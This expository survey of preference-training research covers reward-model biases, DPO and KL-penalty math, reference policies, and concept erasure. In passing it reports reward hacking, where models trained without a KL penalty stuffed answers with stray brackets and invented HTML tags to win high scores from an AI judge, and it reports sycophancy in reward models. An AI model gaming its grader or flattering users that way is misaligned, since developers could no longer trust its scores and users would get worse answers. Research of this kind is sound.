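Labels can also conflict within one dataset. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, examined UltraFeedback, which rates answers on separate aspects as well as overall. In nearly 30% of the samples, at least two of these ratings favored different answers. They trained a small reward model for each aspect and kept the pairs on which the aspects agreed most. DPO on the selected 30% of the data gave better results than DPO on all of it.

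*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar gain from a mixture selected from five datasets. The mixture was 30% smaller than the preference data of Tulu, an open model recipe, but training on it gave better results across 14 benchmarks.

Both methods use reward scores to help select pairs, so a bias in the scores can carry over into the selection. To guard against length bias, Zhang and colleagues balance the training pairs by which answer is longer and add a length penalty, but they don't correct for other traits.

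A more direct remedy is to change the labels. Movva and colleagues first trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25%. The model scored 8.9%, which is so far below chance that it means the model had learned to prefer the unsafe answers. They then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature. After retraining, the model scored 46.2% on the safety questions, and its scores on the rest of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

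This is a large effect for 1,000 labels, since the researchers started with roughly 240,000 votes from two releases before filtering. Developers also use these votes to rank chatbots, and swapping the labels moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on LMArena's rating scale. But the corrected reward model still failed more than half of the safety questions, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it. Someone also has to decide that the voters were wrong, and a developer who considered HH-RLHF too cautious could use the same tool to remove the dataset's preference for refusals.

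### How reward models amplify a small tilt

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced five traits from labels to reward models: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They started with 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used lists or similar structure, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, close to an even split.

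Testing the reward models required pairs of answers that differed in one trait and as little else as possible. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the trait, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the effects of rewriting for effects of the trait. The test used 100 questions per trait, and three people judged every pair.

The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five traits, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. They differed least on structure, at around 15%, because people liked structured answers too, and more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness. Chat models acting as judges also favored flattery more than people did, choosing the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half for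 people.

It may seem odd that a 54.4% tilt could produce a strong preference for jargon, but the usual formula for reward models allows it. Suppose that two answers are equally good, that only one uses jargon, and that annotators pick it 54.4% of the time. The best-fitting difference between their scores is then

ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

The answer with jargon scores only slightly higher, but it does so in every such pair. A test that counts which answer scores higher would therefore show a 100% preference for jargon.

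Training a language model on these scores makes their slight tilt toward jargon visible in its answers. In the formula from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(0.18/β). With β at 0.1, a model that used jargon half the time before training would use it about 85% of the time afterward. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so this calculation shows only that slightly uneven labels are enough to produce a visible tilt.

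The experiment does not prove that the Skywork labels caused all of the skew. The four reward models had the same training data, so the experiment could not compare them with models trained on balanced labels. The human judges also saw each trait in an exaggerated, isolated form, which may have made them stricter about jargon than the original annotators.

The labels can also come from a model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of Gemma, a Google model that judged answers by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

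### Biases in newer reward models

By 2024, researchers had found that reward models tend to score longer answers higher and that both reinforcement learning and DPO make language models wordier. Several groups responded by separating length from quality in the reward model or by correcting for length in evaluations.

Some of those corrections seem to have gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent, on school mathematics problems. They paired incorrect answers of about 184 words with correct ones that were either concise, at about 171 words, or padded to about 477. An older reward model favored the padded answers. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and those models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

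Other biases have kept their direction. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy only on questions that a reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the reward models agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time.

They also found a bias that nobody would notice by reading the answers, a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. They measured it in three steps:

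1. Calculate how probable an answer is under one language model, adjusted for the answer's size.
2. Subtract the median of the same figure for nine other language models. The result is high when the answer is more typical of the first model than of the others.
3. Correlate this result with the reward model's scores, over 4,800 answers.

If there were no style bias and the styles were equally good, the correlation should be close to zero. Its average size was about 0.1 for all five reward models, or roughly 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. It reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models, or 4% to 16% of the variation.

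The preference data is a plausible source of this sensitivity, because Llama, Qwen and Gemma models wrote many of the answers in public datasets. If one family's answers win more often, a reward model can learn to recognize the family. But the measurement doesn't control for answer quality. Text typical of a stronger model may deserve a higher score, so some of the correlation could be legitimate. The experiment also did not vary the training data, which would show where the sensitivity comes from.

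### Repairing the data or the reward model

*Counterfactual augmentation* adds pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed a given trait and had GPT-4o add the trait to the rejected answer, while keeping it labeled as rejected. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones. The rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no real change in scores on a general benchmark.

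Most of the gain came from vagueness, where the conflict fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. The conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The design of the new pairs helps explain this, because the trait is always in the losing response, which trains the reward model to penalize the trait rather than ignore it. That helps with traits the model had overvalued. But the model had scored structure about as favorably as people did, and sycophancy less favorably, so the new pairs moved its scores further from human preferences.

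Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, keep the preference pairs unchanged and modify how the reward model is trained. They use a small second network to predict from the reward model's activations which answer has the unwanted trait, for example which one is longer. They train the reward model both to predict the preference labels and to make the second network's predictions uninformative.

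Earlier methods usually penalized only linear correlation. A score that rises with length up to 300 words and then falls can depend on length without being linearly correlated with it, and a network can detect such patterns. Li and colleagues report that their method reduces length, sycophancy and format bias and improves results on general benchmarks. But it may also remove information about length that the reward model sometimes needs, as when a user asks for one sentence.

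Researchers can also edit a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues computed a direction for each bias in the same way as a steering vector and removed it from the activations. This reduced the biases about length and uncertainty and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point. It did not work for sycophancy, where removing the direction also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. This kind of edit also depends on its reference examples. They built the length direction from mathematics answers, but computed a new one for open-ended questions when they tested the choice among many candidate answers.

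*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of which traits to correct for. The method prepares a correction for each of several traits, including length, confidence and sycophancy, then applies those that most affect the scores on a new dataset, without needing preference labels for it. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. The 18-point gain came on a test in which style and human preference point in opposite directions. Accuracy there rose from 33% to 51%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

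A reward model with readable weights allows a simpler correction. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the score is a weighted combination of ratings for named behaviors, so developers can see the positive weight on sycophancy and penalize it. They can also forbid positive weights for undesirable behaviors from the start. Stronger penalties made the model less sensitive to the user's stated opinion, though some sensitivity remained.

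### Does the pressure move to another trait?

Traits such as length, confidence and flattery correlate with one another and with quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) argues that removing one of these traits from the reward can therefore make a language model rely more on the others.

Their main experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a leading open reward model, with a penalty for length:

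adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest one, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less informative about whether an answer was right. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

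The proposed mechanism is plausible. Expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models already score them low, so a length penalty would further push the language model to drop them. But this may not explain the whole result, because a 15-point loss of accuracy is large next to a rise of 0.04 in stated confidence. Shorter answers may also have left out steps that helped the model recall facts, in which case much of the loss would come directly from brevity rather than from a shift to another bias. The experiment covers one language model and one reward model, and it used a fixed penalty instead of one of the more careful repairs.

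Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Sycophantic answers, which sided with the poster, were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. Penalizing length could therefore increase sycophancy, but in the training experiment the penalty made no statistically significant difference to it. A correlation between two traits makes it possible for training to substitute one for the other, but it isn't enough to predict which trait will increase.

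Developers typically estimate how much the reward depends on length over a fixed collection of answers and subtract that amount, so the corrected reward necessarily shows no dependence on length in that collection. But the language model in training writes new answers, for which the relation between length and reward may be different. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can give identical results on any test that uses the fixed collection and still succeed, overshoot or shift the bias, depending on the model that training starts from. Such a test therefore cannot certify a correction, though the proof doesn't establish how often corrections fail.

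The researchers retested an earlier method that adjusts scores for length. Over all questions together, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model is used to compare answers to the same question. Within questions, all four of the newer reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher on one benchmark, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Using the corrected reward to pick the best of many candidate answers made the results worse in some cases and better in others.

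They also surveyed 30 published repairs, and none was reported in enough detail to rule out substitution. Five lowered real quality in some setting, including the editing method of Fein and colleagues, two of whom also led this survey. For twelve others, the published results show better answers from the language model or the selection procedure but don't cover a full set of other biases, so whether the bias moved remains unknown.

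The overcorrected length bias in recent reward models and the worse results for structure after augmentation aren't clear cases of substitution either, because in both the repair overshot on the trait it targeted. The training experiment is more direct evidence and shows that substitution can happen, at least with a crude penalty on a small model. Lamparth and colleagues also point to three earlier studies that observed something similar without naming it, including one in which reward hacking persisted after a length penalty. Two attributed the problem to incomplete coverage or to a shift in the data.

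Liu and colleagues provide some evidence in the other direction. They trained two small language models with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and with a version of it in which several biases had been corrected at once. Qwen3-4B's average response length rose from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the corrected one. With the corrected one, sycophancy also fell below its level before training, and a separate model rated the answers slightly better. The other language model showed the same pattern for length and sycophancy, with equal quality. Correcting several traits together may reduce substitution, but this comparison did not include stated confidence or factual accuracy, which both got worse under the length penalty.

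## What does a trained model inherit from the reference policy it is held close to?

In reinforcement learning, the reward shapes what a language model learns, while the KL penalty holds the model close to its reference policy, usually the model after SFT. A simple formula combines the two influences, so we can calculate how much each contributes.

### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, π_ref(y) the reference policy's probability for the same answer, and r(y) the reward. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π, so training maximizes the average of

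r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−β ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)) )

The products π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) don't sum to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. The best possible model is therefore π* itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes it as the reference policy tilted toward high-reward answers.

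Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards 0, 0 and 2, and β is 1. Training multiplies the third answer's probability by e², about 7.4, and then rescales all three. If the reference policy gave that answer 1%, the trained model gives it 0.074 / (0.99 + 0.074), or about 7%. If the reference policy gave it 10%, the trained model gives it about 45%. The table also covers two other values of β.

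| Best answer under the reference policy | After training, β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |

The other two answers have equal rewards, so their ratio doesn't change. If the first was twice as probable as the second under the reference policy, it still is after training. The same holds for any trait that doesn't affect the reward. If the reward doesn't depend on length, for example, the ratio of long to short answers stays where the demonstrations put it, as long as the answers are otherwise equally good. When the preference pairs don't cover something, the model keeps the tendency it learned from the demonstrations.

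No reward can raise the probability of an answer if the reference policy gives it a probability of exactly zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of zero, but the textbook notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

### How DPO builds in the reference

DPO uses the same solution, rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The usual formula for preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards, so β ln Z cancels. Define a model's *margin* on a pair as the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss for the pair is then

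loss = −ln σ(β × (model's margin − reference policy's margin))

DPO therefore trains the model to favor the chosen answer more than the reference policy does, which may still be less than it favors the rejected one. The strength of the push on each pair is proportional to

weight = σ(−β × (model's margin − reference policy's margin))

The trained model and the reference policy are usually identical at the start of training, so every pair begins with a weight of one half. The weight falls as the trained model's margin rises above the reference policy's.

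In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) suggest that DPO overfits more easily than reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty because it enforces the KL constraint only at the final solution, not throughout training.

### When the reference disagrees with the label

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs on which the reference policy prefers the rejected answer. In its example, β is 1 and the reference policy's margin is −3, so the rejected answer is about 20 times as probable as the chosen one. Training has raised the model's margin to −1, which still leaves the rejected answer 2.7 times as probable. Yet the pair's weight in the training update has already dropped to σ(−2), or 0.12, when it would be 0.73 with a neutral reference policy, whose margin is 0.

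They call this *premature satisfaction*. At β = 0.1, a more typical setting, the margins would have to be ten times as large for the same effect. Margins that large are plausible for long answers, because a margin sums differences over every token.

Even a reference policy that had already been through preference training disagreed with about 45% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 response pairs whose ratings often conflict. Weaker reference policies disagreed more often.

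The proposed fix, HyPO, treats the reference policy's margin as zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves the loss unchanged. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO and with HyPO, using identical settings. The share of test pairs on which the model gave the chosen answer the higher probability was 55.9% with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO. When a language model compared the two models' answers, the HyPO model's answers won 55.9% of the time.

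The paper also reports an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two benchmarks, but that figure is for the full recipe, which adds a better reference policy and an extra margin. On the Llama models, the full recipe gained 8.9 points over DPO. Without the two additions the gain was 4.7 points, so the change to the loss accounts for about half of the improvement.

The fading signal follows from the KL-regularized objective and is not a malfunction of DPO. In the three-answer example, the best answer went from 1% to 7% while the other two kept about 47% each. The trained model is still more likely to give a worse answer, even though it is exactly the optimum for that β. HyPO in effect changes the objective so the label overrides the reference policy when the two conflict.

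That helps only if the label is right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify noise when the reference policy correctly disagrees with a bad label. For example, a reference policy that refused toxic requests would disagree with LMArena voters who preferred the unsafe answer, and HyPO would remove that resistance.

### Which model should serve as the reference?

A stronger reference policy can help, but not with every model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, gives the scores for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4. Choosing a better β raised the score from 12.36 to 16.25 with the usual reference policy. Switching to a stronger one, the developer's instruction-tuned Mistral, raised it to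 20.25.

The other model, Tulu 2, did best with the much larger Llama 3 70B as its reference policy and did not improve on its original performance with the instruction-tuned Mistral. Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2, so both models did best with a reference policy from their own family. With a strong, suitable reference policy, the best β was also larger than the 0.01 or 0.02 that worked with an ordinary SFT model, as one would expect if staying close to a better model hurts performance less.

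*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) studies a reference policy that has lost some behaviors. Developers often make a small model by *distillation*, training it on a larger model's output, and then do preference training on the small model. Distillation tends to preserve common behaviors and drop rare ones, so the small model is a poor reference policy if the wanted behavior is rare. Cha and Cho recommend doing preference training on the larger model first and distilling it afterward.

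They describe two obstacles. In the *sampling trap*, the model almost never writes the wanted answer, so training can rarely reward it. For example, if an answer has a 1% probability and the model writes eight answers per prompt, it appears for only about 8% of prompts. In the *learning trap*, the KL penalty works against raising the answer's probability even when the answer does appear.

Cha and Cho point out that this penalty approaches infinity as the reference probability approaches zero, but it grows only logarithmically. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 50% incurs a penalty of about 13β on that answer. At β = 0.1, this is 1.3 units of reward. Their language model experiments use β = 0.7, which makes the penalty 9.2 units, more than the maximum reward of about 8.5 in those experiments. The learning trap therefore depends heavily on β, while the sampling trap remains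 even without a penalty.

The first experiment replaces text with points on a plane that form eight clusters, one of which is the target. The larger model can represent six clusters, and the distilled model only three or four. Before preference training, the two models produced about equally plausible points, with average log-likelihoods of −2.27 in the illustrated case. However, the distilled model covered the full set of clusters less well, at −2.96 against −2.01 for the larger model. A test of output quality alone would miss this difference in coverage.

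The experiments used two reinforcement learning algorithms and DPO, with 20 random seeds per setting. Preference training before distillation gave higher rewards and more points near the target in nearly all settings. Training the distilled model for longer didn't close the gap.

The second experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Cha and Cho trained a 360-million-parameter model on 10 million texts from a larger one, each starting with the word "The", and distilled it into a 135-million-parameter model. The reward came from another 135-million-parameter model that represented the target. Both training orders ended with a model of the same size. Over three seeds, preference training before distillation again gave a higher reward and text closer to the target. The final model also covered more of the original range of text when preference training used reinforcement learning,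 but slightly less when it used DPO.

These experiments support the recommended order of steps better than they support the explanation. The two orders differ simultaneously in the reference policy, the starting model, and the size of that starting model. Training the small model with the large one as its reference policy would have separated these factors. Cha and Cho also built the target in the SmolLM2 experiment by sampling the 360-million-parameter model at a low temperature, which favors its most typical text, so the target was not a rare behavior.

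### Reward models inherit too

The solution multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, and the reward can itself be influenced by an earlier model. Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied what the reward model retains from that language model.

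Ten leading open reward models scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and reversed, as expected, when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever.

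The underlying language models show the same split, both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers measured it by treating Llama as the result of training Gemma with reinforcement learning, then using the rearranged formula from DPO to calculate the reward that this training would have required. "Freedom" had a higher implied reward than "love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model.

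They then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stayed roughly constant. It took around 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another research group's pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because the training method was designed to preserve the language model's abilities.

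If the reference policy and the reward model come from the same family, their biases can compound. Suppose the reference policy makes "freedom" twice as probable as "love", and the reward model scores "freedom" 0.7 higher. With β at 1, the reward multiplies that ratio by e^0.7, or about 2, so the trained model makes "freedom" about four times as probable as "love". Christian and colleagues measured reward scores for short answers but did not train chatbots on them, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

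### When users disagree

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether preference training gives users high utility on average when they want different things. In their model, each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers answer x to answer y with probability

σ(s × (utility of x − utility of y))

The larger s is, the more reliably people choose what they value more. (The paper writes β for s, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) A method's *distortion* is the best average utility that any model could reach within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

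If each user compares only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model, has a worst-case distortion between about s and a multiple of s² when the model is not held close to a reference policy. When a KL limit holds it close, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

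Their proof uses three answers. The utilities below fit its structure, with s = 10.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 of every 1,000 users | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 of every 1,000 users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Of three possible answers, A, B and C, C is the best, but the reference policy gives it almost no probability and splits the rest evenly between A and B. Under the KL limit, the model can move nearly all its probability to A or to B, but it can't make C likely. The model should therefore choose A, but RLHF chooses B, which is worth about a hundredth as much as A on average.

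This happens because nearly all the comparisons involve C. A beats C in 0.06% of them and B beats C in 0.10%, because a few users love B. The reward model fits these comparisons, so it scores B above A. People comparing A with B directly would pick A 73% of the time, but in this example C appears well over a thousand times as often as either, so direct comparisons hardly affect the scores. Without the KL limit the mistake would be harmless, because C has the highest reward.

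The failure therefore requires a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the reference policy makes likely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the pairs come from the reference policy itself. The mismatch is realistic because developers often take their pairs from elsewhere, as with the Qwen answers used for Olmo 3. But we can't infer from a worst case how much average utility real systems lose.

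An alternative method, Nash learning, works directly with the rates at which answers beat each other instead of turning them into one score per answer. It aims for a model that at least ties, on average, with every other model inside the KL limit. Its distortion stays at about s/2 regardless of the reference policy and the source of the pairs. With s = 10 and enough comparisons, it therefore guarantees about a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

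### Several references, or one that moves

Some researchers propose using several reference policies, so that one model's quirks have less influence. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution when the objective has a weighted KL penalty for each reference policy. The solution has the same form as with one reference policy, but uses a weighted geometric mean of the reference policies' probabilities in place of the single policy's probabilities.

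In the three-answer example, suppose two equally weighted reference policies give the best answer probabilities of 1% and 10%. Together they act like a single reference policy that gives it about 3%, and training at β = 1 raises this to about 20%.

The paper predicts that using several reference policies will broaden perspectives and reduce bias, but their probabilities are combined with a geometric mean, which is close to zero whenever any one of them is. If one reference policy gives an answer a probability of 10% and another gives it one in a million, the geometric mean is about 0.03%, while an ordinary average would be about 5%. Extra reference policies can dilute a quirk that only one of them has, but they also make it harder for the model to learn any answer to which even one of them gives a low probability. Developers also have to run every reference policy on every answer.

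Another option is to periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again. In the example with β = 1, the best answer goes from 1% to 7% in the first round, 36% in the second and 80% in the third. In theory, three rounds give the same result as one round with a third of the penalty.

Experiments by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that resets do more than that. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a strong reward model in place of human judges. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human-written summary 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference policy and 78.1% of the time with resets. Two other models improved by 8 and 16 points, and a fourth, already at 82.5%, did not improve.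 No fixed value of β matched the resets on the 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers attribute the advantage to the long training between resets, which settles the model where the reward model is more accurate. Resets also required many more training steps.

The evidence on whether updating the reference policy improves DPO is mixed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites one comparison in which an updated reference policy outperformed a fixed one. Yuan and colleagues also found gains of 1.4 to 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, but changes between −1.4 and +1.8 points in the summarization experiments.

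### Doing without a reference

SimPO, a variant of DPO, has no reference policy. Its loss compares the average per-token log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers and requires the chosen answer's to be higher by a set margin. This removes premature satisfaction, and in Yuan and colleagues' tests SimPO beat DPO by 3.3 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings. The trained model still inherits a good deal, because training starts from the same SFT model and makes only one pass through the data.

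As β approaches zero, the model that maximizes the objective puts all its probability on the single highest-reward answer, a result Raheja and Pochhi discuss as *preference collapse*. Even a small difference in reward then determines which answer the model gives. If training ran to convergence, the 0.18-point advantage that slightly uneven labels could give to jargon would be enough to make every answer use it.

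According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the KL penalty in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that without the penalty, the objective doesn't refer to the original model, so training can erase abilities that the reward doesn't measure. The penalty has also served as a defense against emergent misalignment, in which narrow training data makes a model misbehave broadly. However, a larger β can strengthen the hidden transfer of traits between models.

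Ackermann and colleagues compared the options on school mathematics problems, using two sizes of Qwen 2.5. In one version of the experiment, a program checked the answer and its format. In the other, a small language model that could see the correct answer graded the response. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Model as judge, 0.5B model | Model as judge, 1.5B model |
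|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When a model judged the answers, the larger model ended up far worse than before training if the penalty was removed. Models trained without the penalty learned to fill their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. Only the 0.5B runs used several seeds, so the exact size of the larger model's decline is uncertain.

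*Scaling Up RL* (2025) takes a middle position, suggesting that the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to base models, which have to change a great deal to reason at length. For a model that already answers well, the paper keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference policy, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and the model stops improving.

*Gradient regularization*, the last row of the table, uses no reference policy. It penalizes large gradients, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to the model would change the score sharply. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits such as the stray brackets tend to lie on these peaks. They also warn that the method may favor regions where the reward is flat but wrong. Such a region could arise if a reward model consistently gives higher scores to longer or more flattering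 answers. A reference policy that writes short, frank answers would still offer some protection in that case.

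## How do the examples used in concept erasure decide what else is lost?

To erase a concept from a model, developers need examples of it, and the model can also lose other traits that the examples share. Developers commonly use two kinds of methods. Linear erasure edits the activations so that a simple classifier can no longer detect a labeled concept in them. Erasure by fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model responds to an unwanted concept as it would to a harmless one.

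### Removing a direction from the activations

Linear erasure starts with labeled examples, such as rude and polite replies, and the model's activations for each. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold to predict the label. It then removes the direction the classifier uses. INLP repeats these steps until no linear classifier can predict the label, as *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) explains.

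*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers cannot detect a concept if and only if every class has the same average activation. Its method makes the smallest change to the activations that equalizes those averages, which removes the difference between them that could otherwise be used as a steering vector.

Suppose two numbers describe each reply. The first is 1 for rude replies and −1 for polite ones, and the second is 1 for short replies and −1 for long ones. Half the replies are rude. If 80% of the rude replies are short and 80% of the polite ones are long, the average is (1, 0.6) for rude replies and (−1, −0.6) for polite ones.

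INLP's first classifier uses the first number, which predicts the rudeness label perfectly, so INLP removes that number. The second number, which represents length, still predicts the label 80% of the time, so INLP removes it in the next round. The activations then contain no information about length, even though the developers labeled only rudeness.

LEACE does less damage. It sets the first number to zero and replaces the second with

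length − 0.6 × rudeness

Short polite replies now have the value 1.6, short rude ones 0.4, long polite ones −0.4 and long rude ones −1.6. Both class averages are zero, as intended. But short rude replies and long polite ones, which make up 80% of the data, used to differ by 2 in the length number and now differ by 0.8. The four kinds of reply still have different values, so a more flexible classifier could recover rudeness perfectly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of linear methods.

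If half of the replies in each class were short, the average length would already be the same in both classes, so neither method would erase length. Balancing the examples therefore helps for the same reason it does with steering vectors.

Balancing is harder when traits are correlated in the world as well as in the sample. *MANCE* (2026) erases labels from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and measures the effect on the five labels most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated, out of the other 39. Erasing "Male" while keeping the most correlated labels is difficult because they carry some of the same information. Checking only the least correlated labels would miss most of the damage to other labels.

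### Moving a concept to an anchor

The most systematic experiments on reference sets for erasure use diffusion models. These image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, with a network predicting the noise at each step under the guidance of a prompt. Many erasure methods train a new version of the network to minimize

‖new(target) − old(anchor)‖² + λ × ‖new(retained) − old(retained)‖²

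where "old" and "new" are the predictions of the original and edited networks. The first term redirects the target to the anchor concept, and the second, with weight λ, protects the retain set. Anything that the formula doesn't mention is unprotected, and it may change because all concepts share the same weights.

Early methods mostly used one anchor for every target, often an empty prompt or "a photo". In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects other concepts. They chose 25 concepts from five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment). They generated 500 images of each concept with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, and checked whether the concept was among an image classifier's top five predictions for each image. They then erased one concept at a time and repeated the test on all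 25.

Erasing "English springer" with the empty prompt as anchor reduced that breed's score to zero and clearly lowered the scores of the other four dogs. Most concepts in the other groups kept their scores. The damage was similarly local for other targets and in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Concepts that the model already drew poorly, such as "oboe", were exceptions and got worse whichever concept the researchers erased.

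Next, they took one target from each group and tried seven anchors: a synonym, two closely related concepts, the general category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

- The synonym did the least damage to other concepts but was also the least effective at erasing the target.
- Closely related concepts preserved the others best among the anchors that worked. In all five groups, redirecting to a neighbor such as "Clumber spaniel" or "moving van" gave this result.
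- The general category did worse than one might expect. Redirecting "English springer" to "dog" still harmed other dogs, and general anchors erased some targets less completely.
- Unrelated concepts performed about as well as the empty prompt.

Bui and colleagues then automated the choice with a method called AGE. During training, it searches a list of candidates for a mixture that differs from the target but is sensitive to the edit. In a test that erased five classes of object and kept five others, a classifier found the kept objects in 95.6% of images with AGE, compared with 79.9% for the best earlier method and 97.6% without erasure. AGE erased the target in 95.7% of images, slightly less than some earlier methods.

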